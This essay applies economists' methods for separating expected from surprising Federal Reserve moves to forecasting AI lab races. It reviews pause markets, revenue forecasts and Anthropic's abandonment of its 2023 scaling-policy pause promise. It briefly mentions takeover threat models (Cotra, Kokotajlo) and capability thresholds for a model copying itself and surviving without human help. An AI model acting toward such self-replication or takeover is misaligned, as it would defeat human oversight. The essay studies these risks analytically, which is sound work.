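Economists studying interest rates have measured the difference between an expected direction and a surprising degree. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, sets a target for the rate at which banks lend to each other overnight. A study of the 1970s found that bond yields, the returns investors get on bonds, clearly rose when the target did. Studies of later years found hardly any connection. In *Monetary Policy Surprises and Interest Rates*, Kuttner (2000) tested whether the connection had weakened because investors had come to expect most of the changes.

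Kuttner used futures prices to measure what investors expected just before each change. The contracts pay out according to the average overnight rate over a month, so their price reflects the average that traders expect. The price doesn't move if the Federal Reserve does what traders expected, so the size of any move shows how wrong they were. A change halfway through a month affects only half the days in that month's average, so Kuttner scaled up the price movement according to how many days remained. He counted the result as the unexpected part of the change in the target and the rest as the expected part.

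The Federal Reserve lowered its target interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point on 29 September 1998 and by the same amount on 15 October. By Kuttner's measure, investors had expected all of the first cut and none of the second.

He applied this to 42 changes between June 1989 and February 2000. The table shows how many basis points yields moved, on average, on the day of a change for each percentage point by which the target rose.

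| Bond | Whole change in the target | Expected part | Surprise part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-year | 10.4 | −5.8 | 48.1 |
| 10-year | 4.3 | −7.4 | 31.5 |
| 30-year | 0.1 | −8.2 | 19.4 |

None of the figures for the expected part is statistically distinguishable from zero. Hamilton's *Assessing Monetary Policy Effects Using Daily Fed Funds Futures Contracts* (2007) used a different method on data from 1988 to 2006 and also found a large effect, about 43 basis points for ten-year bonds.

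AI forecasters who update only slightly when labs race may still think racing is harmful. Inferring otherwise from their small updates would be the same mistake as concluding, from the first column alone, that the Federal Reserve has almost no influence on long-term interest rates.

Kuttner also found that inaction can be news. In a separate analysis by month, long-term yields responded to surprises about as strongly in the 90 months when the Federal Reserve left its target unchanged as in the 38 when it changed it. Likewise, a forecaster who expected a lab to rush out a model this spring learns something if the lab doesn't release one.

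Two of the 42 changes did not fit the pattern. In May and August 1994, the Federal Reserve raised its target by more than investors expected, and long-term yields fell. Both times it had issued a statement suggesting that it would not raise rates again soon. Investors were learning about both current and future rates, and the news about future rates had the larger effect on long-term yields.

Gürkaynak, Sack and Swanson (2005), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, set out to measure the two separately. They recorded prices from ten minutes before each of 138 announcements to twenty minutes after, so that other news was unlikely to interfere. A statistical test showed that two kinds of surprise could account for the price movements but one could not. They called these the target factor, for surprises about the current rate, and the path factor, for whatever else changed the rates investors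 expected over the following year.

A one-percentage-point surprise in the target factor raised ten-year yields by 13 basis points on average, and a surprise of the same size in the path factor raised them by 28. The target factor alone explained 8% of the variation in ten-year yields around the announcements, and the two factors together explained 74%. The path factor is partly a leftover category, but it is closely linked to the Federal Reserve's statements. Nine of its ten largest values fell on days when the Fed issued a statement.

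One case in their data closely resembles the mild race. On 25 June 2003, the Federal Reserve cut its target rate by a quarter of a point, when many investors had expected half a point. Gürkaynak and colleagues therefore count the cut as a surprise increase of 13 basis points. Investors had correctly expected rates to fall, but the small size of the cut was news to them.

On 28 January 2004, the Federal Reserve left its target unchanged, as everyone expected, but dropped a phrase about keeping rates low for a "considerable period". Five-year yields jumped by 25 basis points in half an hour, the largest reaction to any announcement in fourteen years of data. An AI lab could cause a similar reaction by releasing a model on schedule and announcing in the same post that it will shorten its safety tests from now on.

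AI forecasters can borrow Kuttner's idea more easily than his method. He had a market price from just before each decision. Hardly anyone trades on how severely AI labs will race, and a market on human extinction could never pay the people who correctly bet that it would happen. Kuttner also had dozens of similar decisions to average over, each with a date and a size. AI labs make fewer decisions of any one kind, and people disagree about how large each one is.

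How surprising an announcement is also depends on when the expectation is measured. On the morning of 4 September 1992, the US government published very weak employment figures, and traders immediately began to expect a rate cut. When the cut became known at 11:30, it was a surprise of 22 basis points relative to expectations at the previous day's close, but no surprise relative to expectations just before 11:30. News about AI labs also often leaks out slowly, through rumours, job adverts and early reports. Someone who says an announcement was priced in may mean that they expected it a year ago, or only that they read a rumour a few days before, in which case they should have updated when they read the rumour.

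### Speed as a separate dimension

Some surprises are only about timing. In Kuttner's data, a surprise of one percentage point raised the rates that traders expected over the next few months by only about 0.6 points. He took this to mean that the surprises were more about when the Federal Reserve acted than what it did, and that traders had often expected the change but got the date wrong.

Holders of long-term bonds have little reason to care whether a rate rise comes in March or May, but the timing of powerful AI could matter much more. Two equally severe races, in which the labs skip the same tests, can leave very different amounts of time for safety research.

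The forecaster can include speed by splitting each kind of race again, according to whether very powerful AI arrives early, say within five years, or later.

| Kind of race | Probability | Catastrophe if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Mild, early | 30% | 40% |
| Mild, late | 30% | 20% |
| Severe, early | 20% | 65% |
| Severe, late | 10% | 50% |
| No race | 10% | 10% |

These figures still give 30% for a mild race, 60% for a severe one and 37% overall. But a mild race that brings powerful AI early now raises the forecast from 37% to 40%, because the lost time outweighs the good news that the race is mild.

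If the forecaster learns only that the labs are racing and that powerful AI will come early, the forecast rises to 50%, ten points higher than if the forecaster knew about the race but not the timing. About two of those points arise because an early arrival makes it more likely that the race is severe, and the other eight come from having less time. Learning that powerful AI will come late would instead lower the forecast to 27.5%.

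People who accept the hardware overhang argument would put the higher numbers in the late rows, but they would still need to forecast the date and the severity separately.

The arrival date of powerful AI can also change for reasons unrelated to rivalry between labs. If researchers find that powerful AI is easier to build than they thought, it may arrive years early even if every lab is as careful as a forecaster expected. A forecaster who predicted the labs' conduct correctly but assumed that powerful AI would not arrive before 2040 would then have a large update to make.

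## What had been forecast about the labs, and what came as a surprise?

Researchers had been writing about AI races for about ten years before Microsoft's chief executive announced one in 2023. Most of them described a race as possible, or assumed one and worked out the consequences. Hardly anyone estimated how likely a race was, so it is hard to tell whether someone could have held the forecaster's 90% beforehand or whether it only looks natural in hindsight.

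### Racing in the literature before 2023

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes a race and calculates how cautious the competitors would be. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams also have a level of enmity, e, from 0 if they don't mind a rival succeeding to 1 if they mind it as much as a disaster.

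Suppose that none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

s × e/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(e × n)

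If the answer is above 1, they take every precaution. With μ at 2 and full enmity, two teams are perfectly safe. Five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, so a disaster is 60% likely, but halving their enmity lowers that to 20%.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with the same settings, the risk is zero if nobody knows any capabilities, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everyone knows everyone's. In the last case, the leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows, which is not very cautious if the lead is narrow. There are exceptions, and adding teams can even reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot.

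All of these percentages are conditional on a race, so they could help the forecaster choose the 40% probability of catastrophe if the labs race, but not the 90% probability that they will. The same is true of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which discussed the danger that a project would skimp on safety for fear of being overtaken.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing AGI, meaning human-level AI, could become a race that left too little time for precautions. It promised that if a careful project with compatible values came close first, it would stop competing and help that project. The blogger Scott Alexander quoted this clause in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), and recalled that in the early 2010s, people working on AI safety had mainly wanted to avoid a race. By his account, they had hoped that DeepMind, then the only big AI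 company, would go slowly and get everything right, but the founding of OpenAI in 2015 ended that hope.

Three OpenAI employees gave the fullest account of why companies might race. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argued that safety work takes time, and that the delay matters more to a company with rivals close behind. If one company cuts its safety work to get ahead, the others have a reason to do the same. Drug companies also gain by being first, yet they don't usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues thought this was most plausibly because regulation, liability and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for their makers, and they expected those pressures to be weaker for AI.

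They described this as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios "instead of offering predictions". They assumed at least a moderate advantage for whoever comes first, but pointed to research suggesting that latecomers often do better. They also warned that treating companies as interested only in profit could help make them so. Someone who read the paper in 2019 would have learned what to look for, such as narrow gaps between the leaders and weak regulation, but would have had to estimate the probability themselves.

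Carlsmith came closer to giving one in his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the source of the 65% and 5% figures discussed earlier. He described how competition could make companies more tolerant of risk. He also explained why danger alone wouldn't produce reckless behaviour. If nobody could build planes that reliably stayed in the air, for example, people would mostly not fly. His calculation included an 80% chance of strong incentives to build and deploy highly capable AI systems that make and carry out plans, if such systems are feasible. That is not the same as an 80% chance of a race, because a single company with no rivals could have a strong incentive to build a profitable system and still take its time over safety.

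Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021) tells a story of AI year by year from 2022. It includes a battle between the United States and China over computer chips, but no lab cuts its safety work to stay ahead of another. Kokotajlo later suspected that many readers who thought powerful AI was more than 20 years away had found the story plausible. In his unfinished draft for 2027, AI takes over the world, and he thought the earlier events would be strong evidence that something like this was close. If he was right about those readers, they had expected the events without accounting for them in their estimates of when powerful AI would arrive.

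Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, stated the expectation of a race most clearly. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (Cotra, 2022) argued that a takeover was more likely than not under three assumptions. One, which she called "racing forward", was that companies would keep trying to train the most powerful models they could, without pausing before those models were able to defeat humanity. She stressed that she had adopted this assumption to make the discussion clearer, not because she thought it true. But she expected that if enormously powerful AI was possible, someone, perhaps an authoritarian government, would race to build it, and everyone else would feel some pressure to get there first.

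Cotra attached no number to that expectation, and her impression was that many safety researchers were more hopeful. They thought the labs might push ahead until their models became dangerous, then pause and take more care. A forecaster who gave a race a 90% chance in 2022 would therefore have been more pessimistic than some well-informed people, and it would be wrong to say now that the whole field was certain of a race.

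### Code Red

In December 2022, after the success of OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google declared a "Code Red" over AI, and two months later Microsoft's chief executive said that "the race starts today". Carlsmith noted that people worried about AI had long warned about exactly this, and listed it among the events that had made their fears feel real to him. He declined to work out who had predicted what, or how far anyone should update.

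The two remarks are weaker evidence about racing than they sound, because companies in every industry talk about races. Alexander did suspect, in what he called total guesswork, that Microsoft had skipped important steps when it turned an early version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine's chatbot, which threatened some users.

Carlsmith also mentioned a surprise in the other direction, which a forecaster who counted only the Code Red would have missed. The public had turned out to be more sympathetic to worries about AI than some of the most pessimistic people had expected.

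### Would any lab pause?

From 2023, forecasters estimated the probability that a lab would stop training more powerful models for safety reasons, which would be one sign of restraint.

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic listed security measures that it said it needed before developing models at the next level of danger, which it called ASL-3. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, set up a small play-money market on whether these measures would make the company stop building more powerful models for a month or longer. The market grew out of an argument on LessWrong between people who thought there was a reasonable chance that the measures would force a pause and others who saw them as a checklist that the company could complete whenever it liked. Habryka and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic were to agree on the answer, and they had a list of five other people to consult if they couldn't.

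Traders put the chance of a pause at 21% in early 2025 and 11% that October. One commenter thought Anthropic might well pause for a month or two, make some token improvement and then carry on, but gave only about 5% to a pause long enough to solve the problem properly. When another asked what would happen if Anthropic replaced the commitments, Habryka said he would resolve the market as "No" unless the new ones were at least roughly as strong in every respect. Under that rule, Anthropic's February 2026 policy change probably counts towards a "No", unless a security delay had already lasted a month.

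Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, were more sceptical. One Metaculus question from 2024 was whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would say before 2026 that it had paused its largest training runs, however briefly, on safety grounds. Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) covered an even broader proposal, that three or more labs would jointly commit to constraining their AI's capabilities. Traders on Manifold, a play-money site, bet on the first question in *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*.

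| Event | Earlier forecasts | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Security commitments make Anthropic pause for a month | 21% | 11% |
| One of three labs announces a pause before 2026, on Metaculus | 5%, then 2.5% | 0.1% |
| The same event, on Manifold | 12% | 4% |
| Three labs jointly commit to constraints before 2026 | 10% | 0.5% |

Much of the fall in these figures can be explained by the shrinking time left for a pause, without any bad news about the labs. If forecasters had given a pause a 2.5% chance when the question opened in March 2024, spread evenly over the 22 months until the deadline, they would have given it about 0.3% by mid-October 2025, when two and a half months were left, without changing their opinion. The recorded forecast was only slightly lower, at 0.1%.

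In an earlier question, *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models*, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked whether labs would pause a model before 2025 because they had detected dangerous capabilities. It resolved as "No" for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The ceiling on updates limits how much a forecaster could learn from the absence of a pause. Someone who put catastrophe at 37% and a pause at 2.5% could raise that estimate of catastrophe to at most 37% divided by 97.5%, or 37.9%, so the absence of a pause was almost worthless to them as evidence. It was potentially important to someone who started from the same 37% but agreed with the early traders in Habryka's market about a pause, because their estimate could rise as far as 46.8%.

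The change should be well below either limit, because a careful lab might also have no reason to pause. If Anthropic finished its security checklist on time, it would keep its promise without pausing. Not pausing is strong evidence of racing only if the lab's own rules, or ordinary caution, called for a pause.

Alongside the 12% reading, Manifold's traders gave a 16% chance that OpenAI would voluntarily pause its research on more capable AI before 2027, but a 62% chance that it would announce some cooperation with rivals by then to reduce the pressure to race. Those deadlines fell after the acts of restraint that labs announced in 2026, which came too late for the Metaculus questions.

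### Money

Revenue is the best documented part of the race, and it grew faster than almost anyone expected. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored a year and a half of predictions, including those of a Forecasting Research Institute panel. Some panelists were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting political events.

He also scored *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both co-wrote the scenario, had already graded its first-year predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found revenue slightly ahead of the scenario but company valuations well behind it. In the table, "annualised" revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.

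| Measure | Forecast | Outcome | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion (*AI 2027*) | about $20 billion | 11% higher |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | about $65 billion | 71% higher |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | at least five months early |
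| Leading AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 (*AI 2027*) | October 2025 | four months late |

Some forecasts were too low, but Todd thought his median forecast of $225 billion for the frontier companies' annualised revenue at the end of 2026 might prove too high.

More revenue could make racing either worse or better. It makes the lead more valuable, which Askell and colleagues argue tempts companies to trade safety for speed. But it also comes from customers who can leave if a product harms them, and they list lost customers among the reasons for companies to be careful. A forecaster surprised by the revenue should therefore raise their estimate of how much is at stake for the labs, but use other evidence to judge how the labs are behaving.

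How the labs spend the money is closer to conduct. Kokotajlo's 2021 story predicted that the largest models of 2023 would cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), an interview with him, counts training costs above $100 million among his successes. He also expected the companies to stop building larger models in 2024 and spend their money on refining the ones they had. Companies moved somewhat towards efficiency, but they still trained bigger models that year. Someone who had relied on the story would have found the labs more eager to spend than expected.

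Later forecasts erred the other way. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that the labs' total computing power had grown roughly as *AI 2027* predicted in 2025. But their best guess was that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released that February. They were very unsure of this, since companies keep such figures secret. If their guess was right, the labs were scaling up their largest training runs more slowly than the scenario had suggested.

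A worsening chip shortage also slowed the race a little, without any lab choosing to slow down. Kokotajlo had expected the shortage to ease in 2024 as new factories opened, but most of the factories were late.

### Speed

Todd concluded that almost everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The general public and the superforecasters made the largest errors and AI experts did better, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

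His own August 2025 forecasts for the panel show how large the errors could be. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most of the panel expected that by the end of 2026 AI would do tasks that take a skilled person three hours with 80% reliability. AI reached that point in April.

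The biggest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of those, the Navier-Stokes problem. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of a success like this by the end of 2027. People who fully expected the labs to race could still have been very surprised by how fast the technology advanced. An event that someone thought 7% likely can multiply their probability for a related claim by up to 14, whereas the absence of a pause could multiply a typical Metaculus forecaster's by less than 1.03.

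Todd traced part of his error to not knowing, in early 2025, whether the faster AI progress of 2024 would last. Many of his predictions therefore fell halfway between the faster and slower trends. Such a forecast will miss if either trend continues, even when the forecaster has weighed them sensibly. It would have been a mistake to stay halfway after the results showed which trend was right, but by the end of 2025 he had moved to the faster one, and his predictions improved.

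But progress was slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in February 2026 that their quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised the estimate to about 75% in July. They had predicted that AI would score 85% on a standard programming test by mid-2025, but it had scored 74.5%. Todd put overall progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

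*AI 2027* described what its authors thought was the single most likely course of events, but their median forecasts were later because many things can delay progress. In early 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could take over all programming was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, with an allowance for slower growth in computing power and staff, the rapid advance that follows such AI would come between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The slower pace therefore gave the authors much less reason for relief than it gave a reader who had taken the scenario as a timetable.

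The same results can move two people's forecasts in opposite directions. In the earlier table, which divided races by severity and by when powerful AI arrives, the forecast of catastrophe was 40% once a race was certain. Someone who shared the panel's typical expectations might think the progress seen by late 2026 was twice as likely if powerful AI arrives early as if it arrives late. Their forecast would rise to about 44%. Someone who expected an early arrival to look like *AI 2027*, with faster progress, might think the progress seen was only half as likely if powerful AI arrives early as if it arrives late. Their forecast would fall to about 36%.

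Neither change depends on how the labs behaved. Todd had identified four sources of progress, including longer training on tasks with checkable answers and giving models more time to think. All four kept producing gains, and they might have worked just as well for a lab without rivals.

The time between releases would be better evidence of racing, but few people forecast it. Kokotajlo's 2021 story has an AI companion in 2026 with a slightly smarter version to download every month. This is too vague to score because it doesn't distinguish small updates from new models. OpenAI came close to describing its own future pace in early 2023, when it argued for releasing AI gradually so that society could adapt. Alexander replied that a company serious about this would wait after each release until people had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could. Instead, ChatGPT appeared in November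 2022, Microsoft's chatbot followed in February, and OpenAI planned to announce GPT-4 within months.

Alexander also noticed how short the leads were. A few months after OpenAI released its language models, at least Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable ones. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader whose rivals know its position can be only as careful as its lead allows, so forecasters could have used the short leads from the start as a warning about the severity of the race.

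### Testing, safety reports and promises with conditions

Forecasters most need a record on how the labs treat safety, but that is where the record is thinnest. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine its latest models, compared with months for earlier ones. In March, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro some weeks before it published the document describing the model's safety tests.

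Anyone who expected a race would have expected something like this. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams get ahead by cutting tests short, and Askell and colleagues named safety testing as one of the costs that competition would tempt companies to reduce. But neither paper predicted how far testing times would fall or by when, so there is no forecast to compare with the reported number. On the closest Metaculus question, which is about 2029, forecasters gave a 51% chance that some frontier model released that year will not have had an outside evaluation for dangerous capabilities.

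Without a forecast to check, someone has to judge afterwards how much more probable the news was in a severe race than in a mild one. A forecast of 40% rises to 48% if they decide that such a cut in testing was three times as likely in a severe race, but stays at 40% if they decide it was equally likely in both. They can say they saw the cut coming in either case, and they have no earlier record of which ratio they would have chosen.

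A more specific development is that labs attached conditions to some of their promises. Since April 2025, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. OpenAI's charter had also made its conduct depend on a rival's, but it committed the company to stop racing if a careful competitor got close, whereas the newer clause lets OpenAI relax its own rules.

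Askell and colleagues described the motive for such clauses in 2019. They argued that companies are more likely to cooperate if they lose little when others fail to do the same, and a promise with an exit limits that loss. The clauses are therefore unsurprising in hindsight. They also aren't purely a sign of a worse race, since a company that would never make an unconditional promise might make a conditional one. They are bad news for a forecaster who had expected firm promises, but mildly good news for one who had expected none.

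*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says that Anthropic still commits to some protections whatever its competitors do, including access controls and filters on models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Other measures, which the old policy had presented as commitments by Anthropic alone, became recommendations for the whole industry. Someone who had expected competition to remove every safeguard at once would have been too pessimistic.

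Kokotajlo predicted in 2021 that companies and governments would use AI for propaganda on a huge scale by 2026. He told Collier that he had basically got this wrong, though he was unsure how much was happening out of sight. He had also expected that competition for users would determine how chatbots talk about their own feelings. Collier doubted this because people use the main chatbots for very different purposes, so personality may not determine which one they choose. Kokotajlo agreed that he had probably put too much weight on market forces.

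## What should one abandoned commitment teach about the next one?

Hardly anyone outside the labs wrote down how they expected the labs to treat safety, but Anthropic published its own intentions in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. It gave up the policy's central promise in 2026. The two versions show exactly what the company dropped, so a forecaster can ask how the change should affect their estimates of the danger from AI and of how likely the company is to keep its next promise.

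### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic (2023) modelled the first version of the policy on the US government's biosafety levels for work with dangerous germs. It sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, according to how much harm they could do. Claude 2, the company's model at the time, was at ASL-2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a real risk of catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. For each level, the company listed the security it would need before training such a model and the safeguards it would need before releasing one.

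Anthropic's central promise was to pause training or delay a release whenever it could build stronger models faster than it could meet these requirements. It said it would test for dangerous abilities every time the effective computing power behind a model quadrupled, and also every three months. It promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. In a footnote, it wrote that catastrophic risks from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for its own models to pose such risks.

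Anthropic always said it would revise the policy, but it expected most changes to be small, such as adding a level or adjusting a test. The only substantial loosening it described was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic said it was adopting the policy unilaterally and called the promise to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

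### Smaller changes along the way

Anthropic loosened several parts of the policy before 2026. In October 2024, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six and disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late under the old rule. In March 2025, it gave up a promise to define the tests for each level by the time it reached the level below. That May, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model, and put its ASL-3 protections into effect.

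The second version of the policy also said that Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival reached a dangerous level without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Even so, in March 2025 Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

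Someone who had followed these changes had reason to trust the promise a little less each time, so by February 2026 they had less left to learn than someone who had read only the original.

### What changed in February 2026

In version 3, Anthropic says it cannot commit to following, on its own, the stricter recommendations it makes for the whole industry. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are not "hard commitments", and a Risk Report every three to six months. Outsiders must review a Risk Report if it covers an extremely capable model and the public version leaves out important information.

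Two promises to delay remain, and both depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a model that could do the work of a top research team, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Anthropic warns that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell whether either condition holds.

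Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Second, politics had shifted from safety towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements on its own. The research organisation RAND had judged that the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers was not currently possible.

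Karnofsky also made an argument about incentives in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and he thought meeting the requirements by then would require a pause, perhaps for years. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have badly damaged the company, with little benefit to the public. He felt enormous pressure to conclude the models were not yet dangerous, though he didn't think the company had made any unreasonable calls.

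A commenter called aysja drew the opposite lesson from the same admission. She argued that if the prospect of a pause tempts a company to understate risks, its ability to govern itself is in question, and removing the pause leaves it free to release unsafe models. Karnofsky replied that he had meant psychological pressure, not pressure from executives, and that people can feel such pressure under any system of governance.

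### The defence and the criticism

Karnofsky had wanted such policies to make companies work urgently on safeguards and to try out measures that governments could later require. He said a voluntary pause had never been a main goal. He saw some success on both of his aims. He thought Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to trick into helping with biological weapons without something like the policy, and GovAI credits frameworks of this kind with providing a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. He did not believe that any frontier lab would pause for long because of such a policy, so he saw little harm in admitting this. He feared that if Anthropic had waited to drop the promise until it was about to take effect, other companies would have learned that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient.

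In 2023, Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, replied to a critic who had complained that the company's policy did not make clear when it would actually pause. Hubinger said that the conditions were very clear and that the critic couldn't have read the policy. In the comments under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he defended that reply, saying he had meant that the text was clear, not that it would never change. He added that he had always thought the policies would work mainly by being turned into regulation, which had become extremely unlikely. Oliver Habryka was unpersuaded and compared this to a website that scolds a user for doubting its promise never to share private messages, then changes its privacy policy a week later and shares them.

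Two other Anthropic employees conceded more. Drake Thomas thought the new policy was an improvement but felt something like grief for the old one. He said many employees, himself included, had made the commitments sound much more ironclad in 2023 and 2024 than they turned out to be, which showed poor judgement. Sam Bowman wrote that the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be by now, and was trying to work out which firm commitments would have the most effect. Habryka answered that nobody can do that by making firm commitments and then replacing them.

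Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he called the change a meaningful breaking of a promise. He said employees had told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Ulysses had himself tied up so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. In his view, Anthropic still had to answer for breaking that promise.

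Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, took much the same position. He thanked Anthropic for announcing the change openly and before it had to. But he said that people had relied on the old promises, and that the new ones should count only as statements of intent. He promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a long and costly pause.

Eliezer Yudkowsky said he had never trusted the policy at all, though readers disputed whether he had said so beforehand. He said AI companies break any promise to later do something safe and expensive, and he could recall only one exception. He asked people to update instead of being surprised in the same direction every time.

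Rob Bensinger, another writer on AI risk, was changing his mind about the people involved. Many people who founded or joined the labs had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Bensinger thought he might have predicted the labs better if he had assumed that many such people resembled Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's best-known donor, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. He meant people who rationalize broken promises, take extreme risks and impose those risks on others without asking.

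People argued over whether the change was wise, whether it broke a promise, and what sort of company would make it. Almost none of the argument was about how likely a catastrophe is.

### Hollow and binding commitments

Suppose someone is 80% sure that a lab's safety commitments are hollow, meaning the lab keeps only 5% of those that turn out to be expensive. They see a 20% chance that the commitments are binding, meaning the lab keeps half of the expensive ones. Before seeing how any commitment turns out, they should think the lab is 14% likely to keep the next expensive one.

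Out of 1,000 such labs, 800 make hollow commitments and 200 make binding ones. When the first expensive commitment falls due, 760 of the hollow group and 100 of the binding group drop it. A lab that drops it is therefore 88% likely to be in the hollow group and has about a 10% chance of keeping the next one. The other 40 in the hollow group and 100 in the binding group keep it. A lab that keeps it is therefore 71% likely to be in the binding group and has about a 37% chance of keeping the next one.

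Suppose the same person also puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% now that a race is under way. One lab's promises change that figure only modestly, because other labs are building similar models. The person might put it at 41% if this lab's commitments are hollow and 36% if they are binding.

| Belief | Beforehand | After a dropped commitment | After one kept at real cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's commitments are binding | 20% | 12% | 71% |
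| The lab will keep the next expensive one | 14% | 10% | 37% |
| Catastrophe | 40% | 40.4% | 37.4% |

A dropped commitment cuts the person's remaining trust in the lab by about two-fifths but raises their catastrophe forecast by less than half a percentage point. They could truthfully say the news was already priced into their catastrophe forecast and still have good reason not to rely on the lab's unenforceable promises.

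In an earlier example, a dropped commitment raised the forecast from 40% to 45% because it was twice as likely in a severe race as in a mild one. Someone who thinks this lab would probably drop an expensive promise in either kind of race can learn much less about severity when it does. They gave the event an 86% chance, so their forecast could rise to 46.5% at most.

The result is very different for someone who believed what Habryka says employees told him. Suppose they were 80% sure that the commitments were binding, and thought that a lab bound by them would keep 95% of them. They would have given the lab a 77% chance of keeping its next difficult promise. After one dropped commitment, that falls to 21%. According to aysja, some people had chosen jobs partly because of the policy. For anyone who had trusted it this much, the announcement was a large and unpleasant surprise.

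Each dropped commitment should change the estimate less than the one before. The sceptic's chance that the lab keeps its next promise starts at 14% and falls to 10% after one dropped commitment, 8% after two and 7% after three. It can never fall below 5%, the rate at which even a lab with hollow commitments keeps them. Ruben Bloom, who works with Habryka on LessWrong, saw the 2026 change as the second in a pattern. He said that employees had told him in 2022 that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and that when the company gave this up, its defenders pointed to the scaling policy instead.

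### Which promises count as tests?

This calculation depends on the promise being hard to keep, since even a lab with hollow commitments will usually keep an easy one. By early April 2026, Anthropic had met two of the goals in its new roadmap by launching several ambitious research projects on security and finishing an internal report on how long it should keep data. Suppose a lab with hollow commitments would meet goals like these 80% of the time, and a lab with binding commitments 95% of the time. Then the person who started out 80% confident that the commitments were hollow should fall only to 77%.

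The ASL-3 protections are harder to classify. Anthropic put them in place, which counts in its favour, and Karnofsky described work across many departments that he thought would not otherwise have happened. But the company also said it did this at reasonable cost, and it narrowed the security standard in the same month. Anthropic arguably kept a moderately difficult promise after making part of it easier. That should raise trust more than the roadmap goals do, but much less than a long pause would.

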